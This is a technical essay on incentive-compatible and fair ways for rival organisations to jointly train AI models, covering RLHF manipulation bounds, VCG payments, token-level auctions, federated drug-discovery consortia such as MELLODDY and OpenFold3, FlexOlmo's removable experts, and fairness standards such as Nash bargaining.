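When both groups exaggerate, as in the last row, their reports hide how much each group cares, which can lower the total value they get. Suppose B's true values are 0.1 and 0.9. With honest reports, the model gives the first answer 23% of the time, and the groups' values add up to 1.16. If both groups exaggerate as much as they can, the model returns to 50/50 and the total falls to 1. B loses 0.21 and A gains 0.05.

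Sun and colleagues proved that groups normally have an incentive to lie when they don't pay for their influence. A group that values some answers more than others, but gives every answer some value, can always do better by understating the value of its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report. If that value is already zero, the proof requires a further condition, which Sun and colleagues argue almost always holds.

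### How much damage one labeller can do

Lying by labellers matters because it can leave the model serving most people badly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers k labellers who each compare pairs of answers, where a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. It finds that existing methods are easy to manipulate in this setting.

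Suppose one labeller cares only about detail and another only about friendliness. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, and answer Y scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on friendliness. X has the higher total value, 1 compared with 0.75. But if the first labeller claims to dislike friendliness as much as it likes detail, X's reported total falls to 0.5 while Y's stays at 0.75, so the method chooses Y. The first labeller's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

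Training the model to help whoever is worst off doesn't prevent this. Suppose the second labeller gives each feature a weight of one half, and so values X at 0.5 and Y at 0.375. If both labellers are honest, a model trained this way chooses X, because Y would leave the second labeller with less. After the same lie, X appears worthless to the first labeller, so the model chooses Y.

A single lie can also destroy nearly all of the model's value. In a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, ten labellers each value answer X at 0.1, and an eleventh values answer Y at only 0.01. Y also has a formal tone that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to value a formal tone highly enough, the method selects Y, and the total value falls from 1 to 0.01. The lie works because the other ten have weak preferences, so one labeller's strongest permitted claim outweighs theirs combined.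 A labeller facing ten rivals with strong preferences would have much less influence.

### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives contributors no incentive to lie about their preferences, achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of contributors. With five rivals, that is about 20%. This limit holds even with unlimited data.

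The proof turns preference training into an election:

1. Treat each possible answer as a candidate and each labeller as a voter. A labeller's reward is 1 for its first choice, just under 1 for its second, and almost 0 for the rest.
2. The training method now takes in rankings and picks a winner, so it is a voting rule. If labellers can't gain by lying to the method, voters can't gain by lying to the rule.
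3. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, says that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must be a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter.
4. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's first choice, and the dictator's first choice is everyone else's last. The second choice would be worth almost k in total, but the rule picks an answer worth about 1.
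5. A rule that only ever picks between two fixed answers does even worse when everyone considers both of them nearly worthless.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. Suppose each of the k labellers has a different favourite, but they all share a second choice that is worth almost k in total, while each favourite is worth only about 1. No dictator would pick the shared second choice, so a lottery among them never does. A generalisation of the theorem allows lotteries that also include rules limited to two candidates, but if there are enough candidates, those rules rarely pick it either.

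The bound applies to the worst case, so rivals with similar preferences may lose little. But a consortium would hope for joint training to produce the kind of compromise that everybody finds acceptable and nobody likes best.

### Taking the median of each preference

To avoid the bound, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the kinds of choice that the model faces. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has four steps:

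1. Estimate each labeller's weight on every feature from its comparisons, along with a range of plausible weights.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Score each possible model by its reward under the least favourable medians that the plausible ranges allow.
4. Choose the model with the highest score.

The important assumption is that the model can adjust every feature independently, so that making answers friendlier never makes them less detailed. The best model then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction the median labeller prefers, so only the sign of the median matters. A labeller that likes friendliness therefore gains nothing by exaggerating. If the median is already positive, exaggerating may raise it but won't change the model, because its answers are already as friendly as possible. If the median is negative when the labeller reports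 honestly, exaggerating can't make it positive. The election in the proof violates the independence assumption, because making one answer more likely makes the others less likely.

If the method had direct access to each labeller's weights, honesty would always be the best choice. With real comparisons, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie, which shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. This guarantee requires comparisons that cover every kind of model a lie could produce, not only the best model.

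If everyone is honest, the welfare loss is at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. More comparisons (n) shrink the second term, but only more labellers (k) shrink the first, so the guarantee is weak for a consortium of five.

Even with many labellers, the first term relies on the median being close to the average, and it isn't when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labellers have a weight of −0.1 on friendliness and 40% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so friendlier answers would raise total welfare. But the median is −0.1 however many labellers there are, so the method makes answers as unfriendly as it can. The convergence proof doesn't account for this case.

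### Votes, lotteries and checks against the truth

Other rules without payments also limit exaggeration by ignoring how strongly a labeller feels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that labellers can't gain by lying if a model chooses between two answers to each question by a vote. This holds for simple majority and any other rule under which more support for an answer never hurts it and unanimous support always wins. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't require a dictator when each question has only two answers.

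One such rule draws a labeller at random for each question and follows that labeller's preference. A single model can at least approximate this lottery by giving different answers with the right frequencies, so a consortium doesn't need a separate model for each member. The consortium has to fix each member's chance of selection in advance, which makes the division of influence explicit.

Ordinary RLHF resembles this lottery when it pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if the training questions match those the model will face and labellers always choose the answer they prefer. The methods that Kleine Buening and colleagues criticise let a labeller exaggerate the strength of its preferences because they estimate each labeller's rewards separately, whereas a pooled dataset counts each comparison once.

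Labellers whose choices vary can still exaggerate their preferences. In the two-group example, an honest A would pick the first answer in 55% of comparisons and an honest B in 45%. If they make equal numbers of comparisons, the pooled model gives each answer half the time. If A always picks the first answer, that answer's share rises to 72.5%. A can't raise it further, and B can cancel the effect by always picking the second answer.

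Votes and lotteries can produce very poor results when a few labellers care much more than the rest. Suppose nine groups slightly prefer one answer, by 0.01 each, and a tenth prefers the other by 1. The tenth group's answer is better by 0.91 in total, but a lottery that gives each group an equal chance picks it only 10% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that such a lottery can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, where welfare is measured relative to answering at random.

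The losses were much milder in data on real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in their strength. Competitors may agree less, because they can lose customers over an answer.

A consortium could also give more weight to labellers whose judgments turn out to be right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes a scheme for questions that the platform can later check against sensors, such as whether a road is congested. All labellers start with equal weight, which then changes with their accuracy. Hao and Duan proved that labellers have no reason to lie and that the average error relative to the most accurate labeller shrinks over time. Under a median, that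 error might never shrink, because a median doesn't take labellers' past accuracy into account. But the scheme can't help two banks that disagree about refunds, since no sensor will show which of them was right.

### Charging each group for the harm it causes

If the groups can exchange money, the total-reward rule can work without ignoring the strength of preferences. Sun and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard method from auction theory that charges participants for the harm they cause others. Let S be the other groups' total reported reward minus the KL penalty. Then

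group i's payment = S for the model trained without i − S for the actual model

Without A, the model in the two-group example would give the first answer 40% of the time, and S would be 0.510. If A joins and reports honestly, S is 0.500, so A pays 0.010. If A reports 1 and 0, B's value is 0.434 and the KL penalty is 0.120, so S falls to 0.313 and A pays 0.197.

| A's report | Share of first answer | A's true value | A's payment | Value minus payment |
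|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (honest) | 50% | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 69% | 0.538 | 0.085 | 0.453 |
| 1 and 0 | 83% | 0.566 | 0.197 | 0.370 |

The first part of the payment doesn't depend on A's report. The rest is set so that A's value minus its total payment equals the training objective, calculated with A's true rewards, minus a constant. The server maximises that objective if A tells the truth, so A can't do better by lying, whatever B reports. The payment also deters groups from overstating how many members they have.

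Groups may have to pay even when the model doesn't change. When both are honest, the model stays at 50/50, but A and B each pay 0.010 because each stops the other from moving it. Both would be better off if nobody had tuned the model. But A can't avoid the loss by staying out, because B would then tune the model alone and A's value would fall to 0.480. Soumalias and colleagues point out that this differs from an ordinary auction, where those who don't take part lose nothing.

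A cheaper scheme isn't available if the provider never pays the groups. Sun and colleagues proved that, with a KL penalty, any payment rule that makes honesty the best choice and never pays out must charge at least as much as theirs. The proof of honesty also requires an objective that adds up the groups' rewards, so it doesn't cover training that protects the worst-off group. (Whether total reward is the right goal is a separate question.)

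### Testing the payments on real models

Sun and colleagues tested the payments on Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In the first task, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, one group wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted summaries that rated well on a general measure of quality. The ten members were split three and seven, five and five, or seven and three.

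Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of lie. A group could exaggerate its size, or it could exaggerate its differences from the other group by subtracting some of the other's rewards from its own. A's report of 1 and 0 is a lie of the second kind, since it equals three times A's own rewards minus twice B's. Both lies made the model more valuable to the liar when there were no payments, but with payments, honesty was best in every case tested. To save computing power, they trained one model for each reward and chose among mixtures of the two, so the experiment doesn't show how well the payments work with full training on everyone's preferences.

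Calculating exact payments requires an extra training run for each group, to find out what the model would have been without that group. One shortcut reuses models saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Another stops the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may require the provider to pay some groups. Errors in measuring preferences matter less, because if each measured reward is off by at most ε, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by lying.

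Rivalry and collusion are bigger problems. The proof assumes that a group cares only about its own value and payment. If A also benefits when B's model gets worse, it will exaggerate at least slightly, because a very small lie barely reduces its own payoff.

Groups that want the same thing can also gain by lying together. Suppose a third group shares A's true preferences. If all three are honest, A and its ally each end up with 0.510 after paying. If both allies report 1 and 0, the model gives the first answer 97% of the time and each ends up with 0.543, while B's value falls from 0.48 to 0.41. Each ally's payment is low because the other's false report makes the change look popular.

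### Auctions for the next word

A consortium can also combine several finished language models while they generate an answer. Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, proposed an auction in which advertisers bid for influence over each token, a word or part of a word. Their example is a joint advertisement for an airline and a resort in Hawaii. Each advertiser's model gives its preferred probabilities for the next token, and the auction averages them, weighted by the bids:

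q = Σ bᵢpᵢ / Σ bᵢ

Suppose the airline gives the token "fly" a probability of 0.9 and the resort gives it 0.2. If the airline bids 2 and the resort bids 1, the auction gives the token a probability of 0.67.

The payment works like a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The auction fixes a random draw before choosing the token. In 53% of draws, the airline's bid doesn't change the token, so the airline pays nothing. In the other 47%, it pays the lowest bid that would have changed the token in its favour. It pays 0.30 per token on average.

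Dütting and colleagues also considered averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, which resembles some methods of training language models. But with this kind of averaging, raising a bid can move a token's probability away from what the bidder wants, even if both bidders want the same probability for that token. The payment rule therefore doesn't work with this method.

The auction assumes that advertisers can't misrepresent their models. If the airline falsely reported its model's probability for "fly" as 1, it could lower its bid to 1.4 and still get 0.67. Its average payment would fall from 0.30 to 0.23. This is the same kind of steering as sending exaggerated gradients.

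Soumalias and colleagues raise this objection and two others. An advertiser may pay for most of a sentence and then lose the token that would have named its brand, and its costs also rise with the length of the answer. Their own auction, MOSAIC, generates a set of complete candidate answers, scores them with every advertiser's reported rewards, and picks one at random using probabilities based on the formula from the two-group example. VCG payments can fail unless the server finds the exact optimum, which is impractical for a language model, but MOSAIC's payments make honesty the best choice even with only a few candidates. In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the estimated optimum.

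*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to choosing one token at a time but lets advertisers report more than a bid. For each possible next token, an advertiser reports how valuable the rest of the answer could be to it. The auction draws an advertiser at random, uses its preferences to choose the token, and gives more weight to every advertiser that favoured that token. Liu and colleagues proved that honest reporting is an advertiser's best strategy at every step, and that total welfare, including a KL penalty with weight β, is within β ln n of the optimum for n advertisers. With ten advertisers and a β of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.23.

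In this auction, a single bidder wins the advertisement, and the losers don't care what the answer says. Banks that share an assistant are all affected by its answers, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) instead protects the user by setting a minimum price that admits only advertisements that increase total welfare, including the value of the ordinary content.

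### When one rival is richer

In Dütting and colleagues' auction, an advertiser whose bids make up two thirds of the total gets two thirds of the weight. Dütting and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on combining budget proposals without money, which gives every participant equal weight. Buying influence is the purpose of an auction for advertisers, but it is harder to defend when hospitals share a model for advising patients.

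VCG payments can still have this problem, even though Sun and colleagues put every group's rewards on the same scale, because the scheme assumes that a payment of 0.1 hurts every group as much as losing 0.1 of value. Suppose A is rich enough that payments hurt it only a third as much. A then ends up with 0.497 if it reports honestly and 0.510 if it reports 0.8 and 0.2. The lie gives the first answer a share of 69% and lowers B's value from 0.50 to 0.46. B still pays about 0.008 and gets no compensation, because A's payment goes to the provider.

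The provider could pass A's payment on to B. But the size of that payment depends on B's report, so B would then have a reason to adjust its report too.

Letting groups state their rewards in money would make A's report honest again without changing the result. If A can say that each unit of reward is worth three times as much money to it as to B, the model still gives the first answer 69% of the time. That might be fair if A serves three times as many patients, but it is much less fair if A just has more money. The payments are the same in both cases.

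Giving every group the same budget of credits that it can spend only on the model would remove the advantage of wealth. But payments deter lying only because the money has other uses. A group loses nothing by spending credits it can't use elsewhere, so in a single round of training each group would exaggerate until it ran out.

Rivals with very different budgets may therefore prefer rules without payments, even though such rules can reduce welfare. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) also combines preferences token by token, but it uses criteria from voting theory instead of bids to find a fair compromise. Wealth buys no direct influence over the text, but without payments the participants may again have reason to exaggerate their preferences. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' lottery, honesty is the best choice and wealth has no effect on the weights,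 but the rivals have to agree on each member's chance of selection before training starts.

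## Sharing part of the model and keeping the rest private

Rivals who can't agree on how to divide influence over a model can share less of it. Two banks that disagree about which doubtful payments to block could jointly train the layers that recognise payment patterns, and each could train its own final layer to make that decision.

### MELLODDY's shared trunk and private heads

Ten pharmaceutical companies used this design in MELLODDY, which ran from 2019 to 2022. They wanted to predict how small molecules behave in assays, laboratory tests of, for example, whether a molecule acts on a certain protein. The companies treated their assay results as trade secrets because patents didn't yet protect most of them. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022) puts the main data at about 100 million measurements from over 40,000 assays.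 Cruder screening tests added about two billion more.

The model had two parts. A trunk turned the description of a molecule into a list of features, and a head turned those features into a prediction for each assay. The companies trained one trunk together, while each trained its own head and showed it to nobody. The joint objective was to minimise

Σₚ wₚLₚ(trunk, headₚ)

where Lₚ is the loss on company p's data and wₚ is its weight. The companies rarely ran the same assay in the same way, so they treated each assay as a separate task. They could also agree to share a head for assays they had in common, such as commercial safety tests.

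Each company fully controlled how its head used the features but had only a partial say in what the features were. It influenced the trunk through the assays it entered and the number of measurements it had. More measurements meant more influence because the default weights counted every data point equally. The platform also offered weights that made the companies' influence more equal, but the default produced a better joint model. The server combined the companies' gradients at every training step, so a company couldn't gain influence by taking extra steps between rounds.

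Private heads don't resolve conflicts over what the trunk learns. Suppose the trunk has room for only one feature, and molecules have two unrelated properties. Company A's assay depends on the first property and company B's on the second. If a share s of the feature's variance comes from the first property, A's head can explain a share s of its results and B's head can explain 1 − s. With weights of 60% and 40%, the joint loss is

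0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s = 0.6 − 0.2s

This is lowest at s = 1, where A's predictions are perfect and B's are no better than always guessing the average. The heads can't fix this because the trunk has discarded the information B needs. If the trunk has room for two features, both companies get perfect predictions. A larger trunk can therefore resolve this kind of conflict if there is enough data to train it.

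Oldenhof and colleagues didn't expect sabotage. They argue that a company that needs a good model has no reason to corrupt its training data, because it can lose more accuracy than its rivals do. Their argument doesn't cover the saboteur that Dorner and colleagues describe, which sends false messages and privately subtracts the distortion, although auditing everyone's code would make that harder. It also doesn't cover a company that steers the model by entering more of the assays it cares about, which it could do without breaking any rule.

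### What the ten companies gained

All ten companies got better predictions from the joint models than from models trained on their own data alone. Oldenhof and colleagues report that the joint models were typically 4% better at classifying molecules as active or inactive and 2% better at estimating the strength of an effect. These percentages are shares of the gap between a company's own score and a perfect score, so the absolute gains were small. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own models scored 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 on classification and 0.3 to 0.4 on estimation. A company that started at 0.70 on classification would typically have reached about 0.71.

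The joint models could also make confident predictions about a wider range of molecules, a gain of 10% according to Oldenhof and colleagues and 12% according to the later review. Heyndrickx and colleagues (2022), in *MELLODDY*, found much larger improvements for assays of safety and of how the body absorbs and removes a drug. The final year's run cost about $1.19 million in computing, or roughly $119,000 per company, so even a small improvement may have been worth the price.

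The gains were unequal. Amsen (2026), in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*, quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former principal scientist at AstraZeneca, which took part: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." Companies that put in a little data got more, he said. This is one person's account, but it fits Heyndrickx and colleagues' finding that increasing the total amount of data kept improving the models, but with diminishing returns.

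If Buchanan is right, the companies with the most data had the most influence on the trunk and gained the least from it. The consortium couldn't easily measure contributions to correct this, because secure aggregation hid each company's updates. Losses from joining were limited, though, because for each assay a company could compare the joint models with those it had trained alone and use whichever did best.

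### How closely to follow the shared model

MELLODDY's companies had to use exactly the same trunk and could use completely different heads. Personalised federated learning allows something in between, by giving each contributor its own version of the whole model and penalising its distance from a shared one. Contributor i minimises

Fᵢ(θᵢ) + (μ/2)‖θᵢ − w‖²

where θᵢ is its own model, w is the shared model and μ is the strength of the penalty. At μ = 0, everyone trains alone. As μ grows, the personal models move closer together until they are identical. We can think of MELLODDY's design as an unlimited μ for the trunk and a μ of zero for the heads.

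A higher μ lets a contributor's model draw more on the others' data but also pulls it towards what they want. Suppose five firms each estimate one number, and the right value is 0 for four firms and 2.5 for the fifth. Each firm's own data give an estimate with an expected squared error of 1, and its loss is half the squared distance from that estimate.

1. Each firm's best personal model is a weighted average of its own estimate and w, with a weight of μ/(1 + μ) on w.
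2. The best w is the average of the five estimates, which is 0.5 on average.
3. Leaning on w reduces the random error in a firm's estimate, because w combines five sets of data. It also moves the firm towards 0.5, which is close to the right value for the first four but far from it for the fifth.

| μ | Expected squared error, each of the four | Expected squared error, the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each trains alone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
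| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 1.40 |
| 3.2 | 0.39 | 2.57 |
| Unlimited (identical models) | 0.45 | 4.20 |

The four similar firms do best when μ is 3.2, and the fifth does best when it is 0.2. Above 0.5, the fifth would be better off training alone. Personalisation therefore gives the firms another setting to disagree about, although a low enough μ leaves all five better off than training alone.

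The firms could each choose their own μ, but this also changes their influence over w. A firm's weight in the shared model becomes proportional to μᵢ/(1 + μᵢ), the weight it gives the shared model in its own model. If the four choose 3.2 and the fifth chooses 0.2, the fifth's weight falls from 20% to about 5%, and w moves from 0.5 to 0.13 on average. This has some appeal because the firms that rely most on the shared model have the most influence over it. But the firm that the shared model serves worst has the least influence, and a contributor can still move w towards its own goals by sending false updates.

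### Experts that an owner can remove

Language models can also keep each owner's contribution in a separate part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that lets owners add or remove these parts without retraining the rest. It uses a mixture of experts, a common design in which a router sends each piece of text to some of the model's sub-networks and combines their outputs.

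1. Ai2 trains a model on public data, and every owner receives a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates some of the model's layers to make an expert, and trains the expert on its own data. The public expert and all the other layers stay fixed.
3. Each owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that describes the kind of text its expert is good at.
4. Ai2 puts the experts and their embeddings together. For each piece of text, the router computes a score for every expert and gives more weight to those with higher scores.

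Every expert learns to work alongside the same fixed public model, so the experts also work with one another, even though their owners never coordinate directly or train together. An owner withdraws by having its expert and embedding deleted.

Shi and colleagues tested the design with seven datasets, including news, computer code, mathematics and Reddit posts. On 31 tasks, the combined model scored 41% higher on average than the public model and 10.1% higher than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the data with the same amount of computing. On some tasks, several experts together helped even though no single dataset did.

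The comparison with the public model probably makes the design look better than it is, because the public training data were general web text and some of the tasks tested mathematics or coding. The experiment also had no rivals. One team prepared all seven datasets to stand in for private ones, so nobody had a reason to cheat.

A real owner could try to draw more text to its expert. Suppose the router gives the public expert a score of 1 for a certain text and gives the experts of banks A and B 1.2 each. Each expert's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, so A and B have about 35% each. If B doubles every number in its embedding, its score rises to 2.4 (ignoring a correction term) and its weight to 65%, while A's weight falls to 19%. Ai2 could prevent this by giving all embeddings the same length. But it would still need a rule for how much weight each bank's expert should have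 on a question that both banks claim their experts handle well, such as whether to refund a disputed charge.

### Who owns and controls the models in 2026

Drug companies have continued to train models jointly since MELLODDY ended. Apheris, a Berlin company that supplies the software, runs a network of nine pharmaceutical companies. Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* describes the network's terms. Members sign up for one project at a time, and the participants in each project receive the resulting model and own its weights.

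In the first project, five companies fine-tuned OpenFold3, a public model from Columbia University that predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules attach to them. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson started the project, and three more companies joined in October 2025, according to Apheris' *AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors* (2025). The five companies fine-tuned the model on 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, Apheris reports that the share of molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%. The joint model also did better than any model fine-tuned on one company's data, which matters most to a company deciding whether to join.

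This task has less potential for conflict than training a bank's fraud model. When a company has measured how a molecule attaches to a protein, its rivals have no reason to want a different answer, though they may still disagree about which molecules the model should be best at.

Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains how the project tried to balance the companies' influence. Each company had 16 processors, and the server combined their models after every ten training steps. It waited for the slowest company so that those with faster systems couldn't pull the model towards their own data. Equal influence would also require giving their models equal weight in the average.

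The companies also agreed on quality standards for the data and on a procedure for separating training data from test data, which had to work without comparing structures across companies. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains the same constraint in MELLODDY, where even the fact that two companies had similar molecules was sensitive. Each company in the OpenFold3 project could also test the joint model privately against its own best model. Private tests let each company decide whether the model is useful to it without agreeing on a shared benchmark, though the companies would need one to compare their contributions.

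It is less clear what the public gets back. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the companies would train OpenFold3 "so that the public tool improves for everyone". But if the weights belong to the participating members, the public version benefits directly only if those members release them.

Members can adapt the joint models on their own data, using software that Apheris launched in October 2026. Each company can keep its adapted model private, so its rivals don't benefit from the changes. This gives each company more control over how its own copy behaves, but also a reason to hold back its best data for the private stage.

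Through TuneLab, Eli Lilly gives other firms access to some of its models and, in return, trains those models on their data. By April 2026, more than 600 companies had applied and Lilly had accepted about 50, after interviews assessing their scientific rigour. Selective admission may keep out free riders, but it also means a drug company decides which other drug companies can join. Apheris, by contrast, presents itself as a neutral operator.

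Some people in the industry think that joint training on secret data is the wrong approach. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that it might be better to generate new data together and make them public. AstraZeneca belongs to Ligand-AI, which is doing this with data on how proteins interact with small molecules. Anyone can then train a model on the data for their own purposes, so the companies don't have to agree on an objective, though they still have to agree on which experiments to pay for. Competitors that pay nothing can also use the results.

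### What remains after a company leaves

Companies in Apheris' network can decline to join the next project. Astex and Takeda helped train OpenFold3 but aren't among the four founders of its successor, which predicts how strongly molecules attach to proteins. Apheris' description of the network doesn't cover what happens to a departing member's rights in a finished model, or to the influence of that member's data.

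A company that leaves no longer influences training, but leaving doesn't undo the influence it has already had. Suppose the five firms in the earlier example all use the same model, which has settled at 0.5, and the fifth leaves. If nobody trains the model further, it stays at 0.5, although the other four all want 0. If they keep training and each round closes 1% of the remaining gap to 0, the model is still at 0.18 after 100 rounds. In a large neural network, the influence may never fade completely, because many different sets of parameters can fit the remaining data equally well. Starting again without the company's data would remove its influence, but training can take a lot of computing. The OpenFold3 project used 80 processors for nearly a month.

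When a company leaves, the others can't take back what it has learned from them unless a contract makes it delete its copy of the shared trunk. In MELLODDY's design, deleting the trunk would also make the departing company's private head useless, because the head works only with the trunk it was trained on.

A company that leaves can also expose its secrets. Oldenhof and colleagues report that someone who sees a single company's update can tell with over 90% accuracy whether a given compound was in its training data. Secure aggregation normally prevents rivals from linking a compound to a particular company. But if one company leaves, the others can compare the combined updates from before and after, and if a compound disappears, they can attribute it to the company that left. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest contracts that allow companies to join or leave only in groups, so a company that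 wants to leave might have to wait for another.

FlexOlmo lets a data owner withdraw much more completely. Deleting an expert removes all influence of its owner's data from the combined model, because the other parts never learned from those data. This guarantee is weaker if Ai2 uses an optional step that adjusts all the router embeddings together on public documents chosen to resemble each owner's data. The router's treatment of the other experts could then keep a slight trace of the deleted one. Deletion also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

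The drawback of this clean exit is that the shared layers never learn from anyone's private data. MELLODDY's trunk improved because it learned from ten companies' data, which is also why a company couldn't remove its share. Ai2 set the objective of FlexOlmo's shared layers when it chose the public training data, and the owners of the experts had no say. An owner that dislikes the result can withdraw its expert but can't simply add it to a consortium built on a different public model, because the expert learned to work with Ai2's fixed layers.

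## Standards for fair influence over a shared model

Keeping some layers private leaves rivals with less to disagree about, but somebody still has to choose the objective for whatever they share. The three contributors from the Shapley example make a simple test case. A and B want the model's only parameter to be 0, C wants it to be 3, and each one's loss is the squared distance between the model and the value it wants. Anywhere between 0 and 3, moving the model helps one side and hurts the other, so choosing a value means choosing a standard of fairness. Five plausible standards give five different models:

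| Standard | Model | Loss for A and B (each) | Loss for C | C's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| Weights proportional to Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.46 | 5.39 | 23% |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 4 | 33% |
| Nash bargaining, with no model as the fallback | 1.19 | 1.42 | 3.26 | 40% |
| Smallest loss for the worst-off | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 50% |

C's weight is the share C would need in a weighted average to produce that model. The Shapley row uses the test with two thirds of its weight on 0.

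Most of these results depend on who counts as a contributor. If A and B merged into one firm, equal weights and Nash bargaining would both give 1.5. Minimising the worst loss gives 1.5 before and after the merger, so no firm can gain under that rule by splitting into subsidiaries.

### Protecting the worst-off

The case for minimising the worst loss starts from uncertainty about who will use the model. Weighting contributors by dataset size produces a model that suits the pooled training data, and Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) questioned that goal in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. In their example, most of the data comes from expensive phones, and 70% of those phones' users are technical. If most people have cheaper phones, and only 5% of those people are technical, the model will suit a minority of users.

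Their alternative is to minimise the highest average loss over every mix of users that might turn up:

max over λ in Λ of Σᵢ λᵢFᵢ(θ)

Here λᵢ is the share of users who resemble those in contributor i's data, and Λ is the set of mixes considered possible. If any mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of the users with the highest loss, so the rule gives 1.5 in the example. If the consortium is instead confident that customers like C's will make up between 25% and 40% of users, the worst mix has 40% of them, and the rule gives 1.2. The contributors have to agree on Λ instead of on weights.

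When every mix is possible, the rule's result doesn't depend on how many firms want each value. If 99 firms wanted 0 and one wanted 3, it would still give 1.5, whereas equal weights would give 0.03. The rule also rewards exaggeration, since C could claim to want 6 and get the 3 it really wants.

A contributor with bad data can distort the result too. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (Chaudhury, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes three contributors, one of which has data that no model fits well. As an illustration, one model might give them losses of 1, 1 and 1,000, and another 10, 10 and 900. Minimizing either the worst loss or the average loss would select the second model, although it raises two contributors' losses tenfold to cut the third's by a tenth.

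*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) compares ways to combine groups' scores when training language models to answer survey questions for different countries or American demographic groups. Each group scored every answer by how well it matched the group's views, and the server combined the scores into one reward. The paper tests the average score, the lowest score and an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. Under the adaptive rule, a group with a past score of 0.8 gets 73% of the weight if the only other group has 0.9.

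The adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28% compared with averaging. Surprisingly, it also usually did better for that group than training on the lowest score alone. Srewa and colleagues suggest that training on the lowest score discards what the model could learn from the other groups' scores, and may stall once the worst-off group improves. The models were small, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and the groups were simulated from survey data. Real rivals would calculate their own scores, so one could try to gain weight by always reporting that it was dissatisfied.

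### Bargaining and the option to leave

Nash bargaining starts from what each party would get if the negotiations failed, called its fallback. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over their fallbacks. In the example, a contributor's score is 9 minus its squared distance from the model, and having no model scores 0. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The product of the three scores is (9 − θ²)² × (9 − (3 − θ)²).
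2. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. This divides each contributor's pull on the model by its score, so those with low scores pull harder.
3. The pulls balance at θ = 1.19, where A and B score 7.58 each and C scores 5.74.

Moving the model from there to 1 would raise A's and B's scores by 5.6% each but lower C's by 12.8%. No move to another model would produce percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses, a property called proportional fairness. Under this rule, a larger group of firms has more influence but doesn't fully decide the outcome. With 99 firms that want 0 and one that wants 3, the rule gives 0.21.

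The result depends on how the parties define a score of zero. If the score were 20 minus the squared distance, the model would settle at 1.09 instead of 1.19. *FedHV* (2026) makes the same point about a similar rule for neural networks. It also notes that the set of results a neural network can achieve is generally not convex, so a model may not be the best by this standard even if no small change would improve it.

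Having no model is an unrealistic fallback for a firm that could train its own. But if A, B and C could each train a perfect model alone, each would score 9 by staying out, and they would have nothing to bargain over because no shared model could match that score for all three. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) states the general condition that at least one joint outcome must leave everyone no worse off than the fallback.

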